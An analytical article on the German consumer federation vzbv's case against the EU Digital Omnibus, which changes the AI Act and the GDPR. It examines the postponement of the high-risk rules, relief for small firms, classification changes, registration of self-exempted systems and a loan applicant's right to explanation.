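# The German consumer federation vzbv and the EU Digital Omnibus: its case against changing the AI Act and the GDPR

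## vzbv, the laws at issue and the Digital Omnibus

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) is the federation of German consumer organisations. Since autumn 2025 it has opposed most of the Digital Omnibus, a package of European Commission proposals to amend several EU digital laws. The package has two main parts. The AI omnibus, which became law in July 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The data omnibus, still a proposal in December 2026, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy Directive (the source of the cookie rules) and a group of laws on the use of data.

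The Commission presents both parts as simplification. vzbv does not oppose simplification and has suggested some of its own, but it argues that much of the package instead takes rights away from consumers. Most of the dispute is about which changes simplify the law and which remove rights.

### The federation

vzbv dates from 2000 and has its seat in Berlin. Its members are the 16 consumer centres (Verbraucherzentralen), one for each German state, which advise the public and go to court over unlawful business practices, and more than 30 other associations active in consumer policy. vzbv's *Auf einen Blick*, an overview on its website, puts the number of individual members behind these bodies at seven million. That figure measures reach. It is not a count of people who share vzbv's views on the AI Act.

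vzbv is largely publicly funded. According to its self-description, *Kurzprofil des Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverbands* (January 2025), its basic grant comes from the federal ministry then responsible for the environment and consumer protection. Federal authorities also pay for most of its projects. It gets some income of its own from membership fees and recovered legal costs. At that time, vzbv had 190 regular staff and another 55 on projects.

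The member organisations elect a board of eight, half of them from the consumer centres, and the board appoints the executive director. Ramona Pop has held that post since July 2022 and represents the federation in public and in court. She is a political scientist who entered Berlin's state parliament for the Greens in 2001, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (VZBV)*, a profile by Consumers International, the worldwide umbrella body for consumer groups.

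In Brussels, vzbv works mainly through BEUC, the European consumer organisation, whose members agree on common positions and defend them before the EU institutions. vzbv helps draft those positions and has had its own liaison office in the city since 2012. BEUC's *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband* lists vzbv as a founding member, but this must refer to a predecessor, since BEUC dates from 1962.

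### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The duties in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) depend mostly on what a system is for. A spam filter, for example, is subject to almost none. The Act sets stricter rules for a few practices, uses and kinds of model.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices outright. These include systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The article also prohibits social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters.

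High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to strict duties. Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Second, a system is high-risk if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III. These uses include biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and policing. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow clerical task.

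When a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the bank, which uses it professionally, is the deployer. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. The bank must arrange for human oversight and, under Article 26(11), tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in the decision. An applicant whom the bank turns down can then use the right to explanation in Article 86 to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. vzbv's case relies heavily on the link between these two articles, because an applicant who does not know about the system is unlikely to ask about it.

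Article 50 adds transparency duties for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Providers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because one model can end up in thousands of products. Providers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying systemic risk, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

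The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the legislators staggered its application. Article 113 originally set these dates:

| Original start date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems, the transparency duties and the right to explanation |
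| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I high-risk systems |

In October 2025, when vzbv first wrote to the Commission about the Omnibus, the first two sets of rules already applied, but the rules that matter to the loan applicant were not due to apply for another ten months.

### The GDPR and the cookie rule

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Anyone who wants to use such data needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if the person's own interests do not outweigh the company's. People can ask what data a company holds about them, have errors corrected, object to some uses and demand deletion in certain cases. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive protects the user's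 device. Anyone who wants to store information on a phone or computer, or read information from it, needs the user's prior consent, whether or not the information is personal data. The exception is when this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The rule covers cookies, advertising identifiers and tracking pixels.

vzbv has a history with this rule. It brought the *Planet49* case, in which the Court of Justice of the EU held in 2019 that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent to cookies.

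### From the call for evidence to the October filing

The Commission held a call for evidence, a request for public comment before it drafts a proposal, from 16 September to 14 October 2025. Its announcement, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), framed the effort in terms of competitiveness. The Commission wanted companies to have at least a quarter less administrative work, and small and medium-sized ones at least 35% less. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules" without lowering standards of fairness and safety online. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the call covered data laws, cookies, the reporting of cybersecurity incidents, the smooth application of the AI Act, and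 electronic identification.

By then companies were asking for a "stop-the-clock", a postponement of the dates from which parts of the AI Act apply, and some wanted two years. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had also suggested a pause. On 22 September Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told a European Parliament committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", according to Kroet's Euronews article *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which fell short of an overall moratorium but covered most of what the companies had asked for.

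vzbv sent in its answer during this interval. vzbv's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) is a 15-page paper in English with the date 10 October and the slogan "Simplification Yes – Deregulation No" in its title. There was no draft law to comment on yet. vzbv was replying to a short description of the Commission's plans and to demands then circulating in Brussels and Berlin, so the paper is largely a list of things the Commission should not do. It cannot serve as a critique of the AI omnibus as the Commission later wrote it, and some of what vzbv warned against never came. It feared, for instance, that the prohibitions in Article 5 would become weaker, whereas the final law added to them.

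The paper has five subjects. On ePrivacy, vzbv asked for more regulation, including a ban on tracking and profiling for advertising and binding signals that would let users state their privacy choices once. The call did not cover amending the GDPR, as vzbv noted, but the paper devoted a chapter to it because politicians were calling for changes, and the November package did reopen it. In that chapter, vzbv opposed exempting small and medium-sized firms from the GDPR altogether, an idea it attributed to the German government. Public funding has evidently not kept vzbv from opposing the government in public. The chapter also contains most of the simplification vzbv supported: guidance, model contracts and standard texts for small firms, and lighter paperwork where the risk is low. On the two remaining subjects, vzbv asked that simpler reporting of cybersecurity incidents not make reports less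 detailed or less frequent, and that online marketplaces be liable alongside traders who break EU law.

The AI Act chapter is about three pages long and contains seven demands, each beginning with "No" and briefly explained. They concern a delay, relief for smaller firms, the scope of the high-risk class, the prohibitions, the core duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, labelling, and the right to explanation. The chapter has no footnotes. vzbv cites surveys, Commission reports and other evidence in the chapters on ePrivacy and the GDPR, but on the AI Act it argues only from the articles of the law. It can therefore show which rights a change would remove or postpone, but it does not estimate how many consumers would suffer, how badly, or what the duties cost companies.

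The paper's summary also contains a slip that could mislead anyone who reads only that part. In it, vzbv writes that the Omnibus, in merging reporting and documentation duties with those in other laws, "must weaken" the provisions of the AI Act that protect consumers. A "not" is plainly missing, since vzbv demands the opposite in the surrounding sentences and writes in the body of the paper that the merger "must not lead to a weakening" of these safeguards.

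### Two proposals, two speeds

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published both proposals, the AI omnibus as COM(2025) 836 and the data omnibus as COM(2025) 837. Pop responded the next day in a short vzbv press statement, *Simplifying EU Digital Legislation* (2025), saying that looser rules would hand companies "loopholes on a silver platter" and weaken consumer rights. The statement also makes an economic argument that runs through vzbv's papers: people use digital services such as AI only if they trust them, so damaging that trust would also damage the market the EU wants to help. Pop did not name any article of the proposals, and for detail the press page pointed to the October paper, which predated them. Fuller papers followed in December 2025 and April 2026.

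The Commission needed the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first, and then all three institutions negotiate a common text in talks called a trilogue. The AI omnibus had a deadline because the high-risk rules for Annex III would start on 2 August 2026 unless a new law postponed them first. The legislators separated the AI omnibus from the rest of the package for that reason, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

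The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of those who took part, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Its full title, as listed in the EU's legal database (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), shows that it also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission had not proposed to change.

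The data omnibus faced no such deadline and has moved much more slowly. The Council agreed its position only on 21 October 2026, and it departed from the Commission's proposal on cookies and the definition of personal data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The German government's objections differed from vzbv's. On cookies, it had warned of harm to the European economy and wanted the Commission to study the effects of the change beforehand.

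Parliament has not yet settled its position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and the trilogue cannot begin until it has. Opponents of the data omnibus therefore still have a chance to influence the outcome. On 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Commission presented the package, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions, academics and companies called on the legislators not to weaken data protection and the confidentiality of communications. The French human rights league LDH, one of the signatories, published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

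## Why vzbv opposed delaying the AI Act

"No delay" is the first of the seven demands in the AI Act chapter of vzbv's October 2025 filing. vzbv's legal reason was that several consumer rights in the Act depend on one another, so postponing one would disable the rest. Its political reason concerned public trust.

vzbv's legal argument starts with Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk AI system. If a bank has no such duty, vzbv argued, its customers cannot tell that it is using the system and so cannot demand an explanation under Article 86. Consumer organisations also cannot check whether companies respect the prohibitions in Article 5 if nobody identifies the systems. vzbv counted the right to explanation among "the few enforceable rights" that the Act gives consumers.

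### From the notice to the explanation

vzbv calls the duty in Article 26(11) "labelling", which is not quite right. According to the wording in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, "shall inform the natural persons that they are subject to the use" of the system. This is a notice from the bank to the applicant. It is not a mark on a product that anyone can see.

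A notice helps the applicant at least as much as a label, but the right to an explanation does not strictly depend on one. Article 86 of the AI Act gives this right to anyone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who only suspects that software was involved can write to the bank and ask. A delay makes such requests rarer, but vzbv overstates this by writing that it would make them "impossible".

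The argument that notices under Article 26(11) would help expose prohibited practices is weaker. Article 5 covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A shopping app that manipulates its customers may fall outside Annex III, in which case no notice would expose it. Consumer organisations also learn of the notices only when consumers come forward. The argument is strongest where a high-risk use is similar to a prohibited one, as credit scoring is to social scoring. If enough rejected applicants brought their notices to a consumer centre, vzbv would at least know which lenders to look at.

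### A loan refused in October 2026

Suppose a woman applies to a German bank for a loan. Software scores her application, a loan officer reviews the score and her payslips, and the bank turns her down in October 2026.

Under the original dates, Articles 26(11) and 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026, so the bank would have had to notify her and, if she asked, give her an explanation. The loan officer's involvement would not have changed this, because Article 86 also covers decisions a human makes based on the system's output.

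vzbv's filing does not mention a large exception. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank had been using the same software since 2025, the applicant would have had neither right in October 2026, even without the Omnibus.

The duty to notify her under Article 26(11) does not apply until 2 December 2027. The article is in Chapter III, Section 3, and the adopted text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to that date for Annex III systems.

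It is harder to say whether she can still demand an explanation, because the amending law did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. On this reading, the right to explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It probably does not help her, however, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the legislators postponed Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk. She could reply that credit scoring is plainly on the list. But the bank could then rely on Article 111(2), whose cut-off the legislators moved along with the high-risk rules. Even if the software already counts as high-risk, it was on the market before December 2027, so the Act does not yet bind the bank in using it. vzbv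 had warned that postponing the classification would block the right to explanation, and it seems to have been right about this.

For some consumers, the wait will be much longer than the postponement itself. According to a recital to the amending law, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company could launch scoring software in autumn 2027 and sell it to banks for years outside the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private lenders have no such deadline. BEUC, vzbv's European umbrella group, opposed this extension in *AI Omnibus*, an April 2026 paper for the trilogue.

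### What the GDPR offers her

vzbv traces the GDPR's right to an explanation to Article 22, the article on fully automated decisions. More exactly, the right comes from Article 15(1)(h), read together with Article 22(1), as a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

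The main ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms an ordinary person can understand, which personal data had gone into the result and how, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough.

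The loan officer's involvement makes it harder for the applicant to get an explanation under the GDPR. vzbv concluded that the GDPR helps only where no human is involved in the decision. Article 22 is limited in this way, but the Court has interpreted the article broadly. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a 2023 case about a refused loan and Germany's best-known credit bureau, it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the applicant's bank buys its scores from a bureau and its officers nearly always follow them, she may be able to get an explanation from the bureau even though a human signed the refusal.

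She has no such claim if the officer really weighed the score against her payslips and other information. Article 86 should fill this gap. Under its third paragraph, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so vzbv was right to call the two rules complementary. But the gap is narrower than vzbv's filing suggests, because the filing does not account for the *SCHUFA* ruling.

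### The case for delay

vzbv's political argument is that a delay would show the Commission yielding to "a narrow group of industry actors" and sacrificing consumer rights for short-term commercial interests. People would then lose trust in the EU's promise to protect them, and digital regulation would lose legitimacy. vzbv offers no evidence for this prediction. It also does not discuss the main reason companies gave for wanting more time, which was that the technical standards were late.

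This is a serious omission. The AI Act sets out the duties on high-risk systems in fairly general terms. For example, it does not specify how accurate a credit score has to be or how to measure its accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Without them, each provider has to interpret the Act itself and may find later that an authority disagrees.

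Four days after vzbv's filing, the European AI Forum, which speaks for European AI companies and start-ups, asked for the Act's duties and penalties to be delayed by at least 12 to 24 months. Its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) describes the standards as unlikely to be ready well before August 2026. Even if they appeared in the first half of that year, providers would have only a couple of months to apply them, while the Forum cites unnamed studies that put the time needed at 12 months or more. The Forum also complained of vague terms in the Act and estimated that preparing one high-risk system can cost a start-up tens of thousands of euros.

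The Commission largely agreed. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists missing standards and guidance, but also governments that had been slow to name supervisory authorities and the bodies that assess products. Germany was one of them. The Act's governance chapter has applied since August 2025, according to the original dates in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, yet the German bill to implement the Act was still before the Bundestag in March 2026. If the Act had started on time, consumers in some countries would therefore have had rights that no authority was ready to enforce. Countries might also have interpreted the same duty differently.

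These are good reasons to postpone the technical duties, regardless of what a narrow group of companies wants. They are much weaker reasons for postponing the notice, because a bank can add a sentence to its letters without a European standard.

The amended Article 113 already exempts Article 6(5), on classification guidelines, from the postponement of Sections 1 to 3. The legislators could also have exempted Article 26(11) and the classification of Annex III systems, with a matching change to the exception for older software.

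Companies would have faced some difficulties without a delay. They were still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk, and the boundaries are not always clear. In its *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025), the German digital industry association BVDW gave the example of fraud detection in online shops, which may or may not fall under the exemption for detecting financial fraud. A bank might also struggle to explain a score if the software's provider did not yet have to document how it works. But neither problem prevents a bank from telling a loan applicant that software scored her.

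The Commission did not examine a split start. It did no impact assessment because it said the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it "could meaningfully" compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the scope and content of the duties would stay the same. That overlooks the people affected by banks' and insurers' decisions during the delay. vzbv did not propose a split start either. It opposed any delay, which made its position easier to reject, because the missing standards were a good argument against most of it.

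### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that standards or other support tools were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for Annex I systems. If the Commission made no decision, they would apply from fixed latest dates, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* sets out.

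Both sides disliked the uncertainty over when the rules would start. BVDW welcomed the extra time and the link to standards but found the mechanism too complicated to plan around. It wanted a binding timetable and opposed letting the Commission trigger the start with guidelines alone. In April 2026, BEUC still opposed any delay but asked that, if there had to be one, it be "unconditional and non-renewable".

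The legislators dropped the condition and made the latest dates the actual dates:

| Rules | Original start | Commission proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
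| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 2 August 2026 |

The delay is therefore 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, within the range the European AI Forum had requested. Consumers can no longer benefit from an earlier start if the standards are finished sooner, but they have definite dates, which a later law could move again. The amending law's recitals urge the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays.

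vzbv did better on Article 50. The duties on chatbots and deepfakes kept their original date. BVDW had asked for at least six more months for both providers and deployers of generative AI, but deployers got no extension. Providers whose systems were already on the market got four months to add machine-readable marks, and that period ended on 2 December 2026. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), a guide by the Luxembourg industry federation.

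FEDIL tells its members that the Article 50 duties cover all systems, whenever they came onto the market. In *KI-Omnibus* (2026), however, the German law firm SZA treats it as an open question whether the duty to disclose a chatbot covers those already on the market, but still advises companies to check their older systems.

None of this helps the loan applicant much. Article 50 would help her if she had discussed the loan with the bank's chatbot, but it does not require the bank to disclose a scoring system that works in the background.

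### Who would enforce the right in Germany

Even after December 2027, the right to explanation will be of limited use if a bank can ignore a request without consequences. vzbv raised this problem at a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on the German bill on 23 March 2026. The bill gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

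*Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (Blinn, 2026), vzbv's paper for the hearing, pointed out that the bill's explanatory notes list the prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties among the authorities' tasks but leave out the chapter containing Article 86. vzbv wanted the notes to state explicitly that the authorities supervise the right to explanation, so that they would have to act if a company refused to give an explanation or sent an empty answer. It also asked that the agency give consumers practical help in using the right.

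The bill lets consumers send any complaint about AI to the agency, which passes it to the responsible authority. vzbv supported this but wanted consumers to be able to deal with that authority through the same online portal until the case is closed. It also wanted the AI Act added to the German law on injunctions, to match an EU change that allows consumer organisations to enforce the Act in civil courts. This would help vzbv police the prohibitions more than the notices in Article 26(11) would, because it could then take a company to court itself. vzbv also proposed an independent advisory board of 16 members, with eight seats for civil society, four for researchers and four for business associations.

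The paper's most concrete criticism is that the agency would have too few staff. A ministry draft of August 2025 planned 129 posts at the agency for the AI Act, but the bill provided for 43. Blinn compared this with the 99 posts planned for the agency's work under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and argued that supervising AI is more technical work. The later start of the high-risk rules might justify hiring more slowly, but it does not explain why the agency would need only a third of the staff once they apply.

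## Why vzbv opposed exemptions and weaker duties in the AI Act

An exemption from the AI Act would outlast the delay to the high-risk rules, which ends on fixed dates. In October 2025 vzbv therefore also opposed lasting changes: relief for smaller companies, a narrower class of high-risk systems, and weaker duties and prohibitions. The Commission later proposed only some of these. It also proposed ending public registration for systems whose providers declare them not to be high-risk, a change vzbv had not specifically warned about.

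### Small firms and small mid-caps

vzbv holds that duties should depend on what a system can do to people. The size of the company behind it, vzbv wrote, is "irrelevant to the risk it poses to consumers". This is especially plausible for software. A start-up with 20 employees can sell a scoring program to a dozen banks, and the program may then assess more people than one that a large bank built for itself.

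However, the AI Act already made some allowances for company size. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, could submit simplified technical documentation. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten, could also use a simpler quality management system, the written procedures for testing a product, managing data and handling faults. For SMEs, the maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while larger companies face the higher of the two. vzbv objected only to extending these allowances, although its principle, strictly applied, would count against the existing ones too.

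The Commission wanted to extend much of this relief to small mid-caps so that growing companies would not suddenly face the full rules for large enterprises. Small mid-caps have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 employees. A recital in the adopted text on EUR-Lex adds that they face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs.

Companies mainly argue that many compliance costs are fixed. Documenting a scoring program costs about the same whether three banks buy it or three hundred, so the cost per customer is higher for a small supplier. The European AI Forum complained that "duplicate documentation and assessments" were among the burdens that fell disproportionately on start-ups and SMEs. If only large suppliers can afford to comply, banks and their customers will have fewer products to choose from. vzbv did not respond to this argument in its filing.

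The legislators adopted the extension, though not for every kind of relief:

| Relief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management system | Microenterprises | All SMEs |
| Priority access to the planned EU-level sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | None | SMEs and small mid-caps |

Most of this relief changes how a company shows that it complies. A small provider's scoring program must still be accurate, and its training data must still be representative. Article 17, on quality management, also requires providers of every size to keep the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. The relief is close to vzbv's own proposal for the GDPR, which asked for templates and checklists specifically for SMEs.

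Consumers still face some risk, because an authority investigating a skewed credit score relies on the provider's documentation. How much a small provider may leave out of it depends on a form that the Commission has to draw up.

The legislators also weakened the AI literacy duty for companies of every size, justifying this partly by the burden on smaller ones. Article 4 of the Act originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, for example so that a loan officer could judge a score. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, had lobbied against this "blanket" duty. Under the softened version, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. vzbv's October filing does not mention Article 4.

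### Products in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the safety law for that product. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly. Instead, the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each product over time.

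vzbv opposed taking Annex I out of the Act. It argued that the Act complements product law, which does not sufficiently address the risks of AI. It gave no example of a product or of a gap in the law. A skin-cancer app would be a possible one: it could do well on average but badly on dark skin, a fault that the Act's rules on representative data target. The legislators themselves support vzbv's general point in a recital. They list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency as risks that the Act addresses without duplicating product law.

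The Federation of German Industries, BDI (2026), instead asked the legislators to merge the two sections of Annex I and treat all the products it covers as they treat cars. It argued that the bodies that assess machinery and medical devices are already working at capacity, so new AI duties could delay products. Manufacturers also did not know whether the coming AI standards would fit those they already follow. BDI expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and estimated that implementing even one would take at least 12 months.

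BDI wanted sector laws for products to adopt the AI Act's requirements gradually, but also wanted to forbid those laws from going beyond the Act. Until the EU amended the law for a given product, few AI-specific duties would have protected the consumers who used it. Afterwards, that law still could not have been stricter than the Act, even if the product turned out to need stricter rules.

The legislators moved only one group of products, machinery, which includes lawnmowers and power tools as well as factory robots. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, this amendment came at short notice and "long remained contentious". The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Annex I rules start. If the Commission meets that date, there should be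 no gap in the requirements.

For the products that remain in Section A, the legislators compromised. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies can skip particular duties because product law already protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. This settles the dispute better than either side's general claim, because it requires comparing the two laws requirement by requirement. But the Commission will make that comparison, and Parliament and the Council can only object to the result.

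The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, the definition would normally exclude software that sends an empty cabin to the busiest floor but would still cover software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger. This was a loss for vzbv, which had opposed any weakening of the classification rules in Article 6, but the exception for dangerous failures should keep it small.

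### Uses in Annex III

Annex III matters more for the loan applicant because it lists uses of AI rather than products. vzbv said biometrics, education, credit scoring and insurance must stay under strict rules because they affect consumers, but it did not describe what goes wrong in any of these areas. In education, Annex III covers systems that decide on admissions or mark students' work. In insurance, it covers only life and health policies, so software that prices car insurance is not high-risk even under the original Act.

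BDI asked the legislators to remove some areas from Annex III, whereas vzbv wants the list updated regularly in consumers' interests. Its entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *Die europäische KI-Verordnung soll verbraucherfreundlich gestaltet werden* (2025), lists this among its aims. The four areas vzbv had named remain in Annex III under the adopted law.

A listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, provided that it does one of the following:

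- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of these it does. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example their finances or reliability. The software that scored the loan applicant therefore does not qualify for the exemption, though a program that only checks whether her form is complete probably does.

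Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a program reads loan applicants' payslips and flags those that look inconsistent. Its provider might call this preparation for the loan officer's decision, while a consumer organisation might call it an evaluation of the applicant's reliability. The provider makes the first classification, and no authority has to approve it before the program goes on sale. If the provider is wrong and nobody notices, the bank will not tell applicants about the program, and they will have little reason to ask for an explanation.

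The legislators did not change this test. They also left the central duties on risk management and accuracy in Articles 9 and 15 largely alone for Annex III systems. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including banks that score borrowers, to assess beforehand how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. BDI wanted to delete it, arguing that the GDPR's data protection impact assessment covers "practically the same concerns". The legislators kept it but let deployers reuse the relevant parts of their GDPR assessment, which is close to the kind of simplification vzbv says it wants.

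They also allowed more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Only providers of high-risk systems could do this before. Now a bank may also use such data to check whether its scoring program treats minorities unfairly, if this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. It must protect the data and delete them afterwards. This could make scores fairer, but more companies may handle sensitive data. The new article does not require a bank that uses software it has bought to look for bias.

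### Registration of self-exempted systems

The original Act had a check on providers that exempted themselves. Under Article 49(2), they had to register the system in a public EU database before selling it. The entry had to include the system's purpose, the exemption the provider relied on and a short summary of its reasons.

The Commission proposed to drop this duty. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to an authority on request. The industry associations BDI and BVDW welcomed the change, and KIBV counted it among the proposals that met its own demands. Their position has some logic, since a system that really does only clerical work poses little danger and registering it takes time.

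vzbv objected in a separate paper on the AI omnibus in December 2025. *Digitaler Omnibus im Kontext Künstlicher Intelligenz gefährdet Verbraucherrechte* (2025), a notice of 12 December on the German website datensicherheit.de, summarises its case: the planned changes could massively weaken consumer rights, so transparency and protective mechanisms must remain, including registration. The separate paper also appears in a footnote to vzbv's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2025), its statement on the data omnibus of the same date.

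The notice loosely describes the demand as keeping registration for "high-risk AI". The dispute concerned systems in sensitive areas whose providers say they are not high-risk. The Commission did not propose to end registration for systems that providers accept are high-risk. Outsiders arguably most need to see the entries for the disputed systems, because a mistaken or self-serving classification also removes the other safeguards.

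AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, made a similar case. It warned that without registration, no safeguard would remain for transparency, public accountability and oversight. That goes too far, because authorities could still have demanded the provider's assessment, though only for systems they knew existed. With a public register, authorities, vzbv, journalists and competitors can all look for suspicious exemptions.

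The legislators rejected the Commission's proposal and kept the registration requirement. They called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information providers have to enter. This is vzbv's clearest success on the AI omnibus, although other organisations wanted the same thing and nothing shows that vzbv's paper changed the outcome.

The register will help organisations more than individuals. A private bank does not have to list the systems it uses, so a rejected applicant cannot find the payslip program by looking up her bank. vzbv could find the program's entry, question the exemption and complain to the authority, but only if the remaining information is detailed enough to show an outsider why the provider considers its system exempt.

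### General-purpose models

vzbv also opposed any weakening of Articles 53 and 55, which cover general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, the information that a provider gives to companies building on its model must cover what the model can and cannot do. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

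Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against theft and attack.

vzbv's filing devotes a single bullet point to the two articles. It groups them with the high-risk duties and gives one reason for all of them: they help to make systems accurate and non-discriminatory, and so protect consumers "directly and indirectly". For general-purpose models, the protection is mostly indirect. Suppose a software company builds a loan adviser on a large language model. It did not train the model and cannot easily tell where it fails, so it needs the information under Article 53 to make its own product safe. Testing under Article 55 can also catch a fault before thousands of products inherit it. vzbv does not spell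 out either step.

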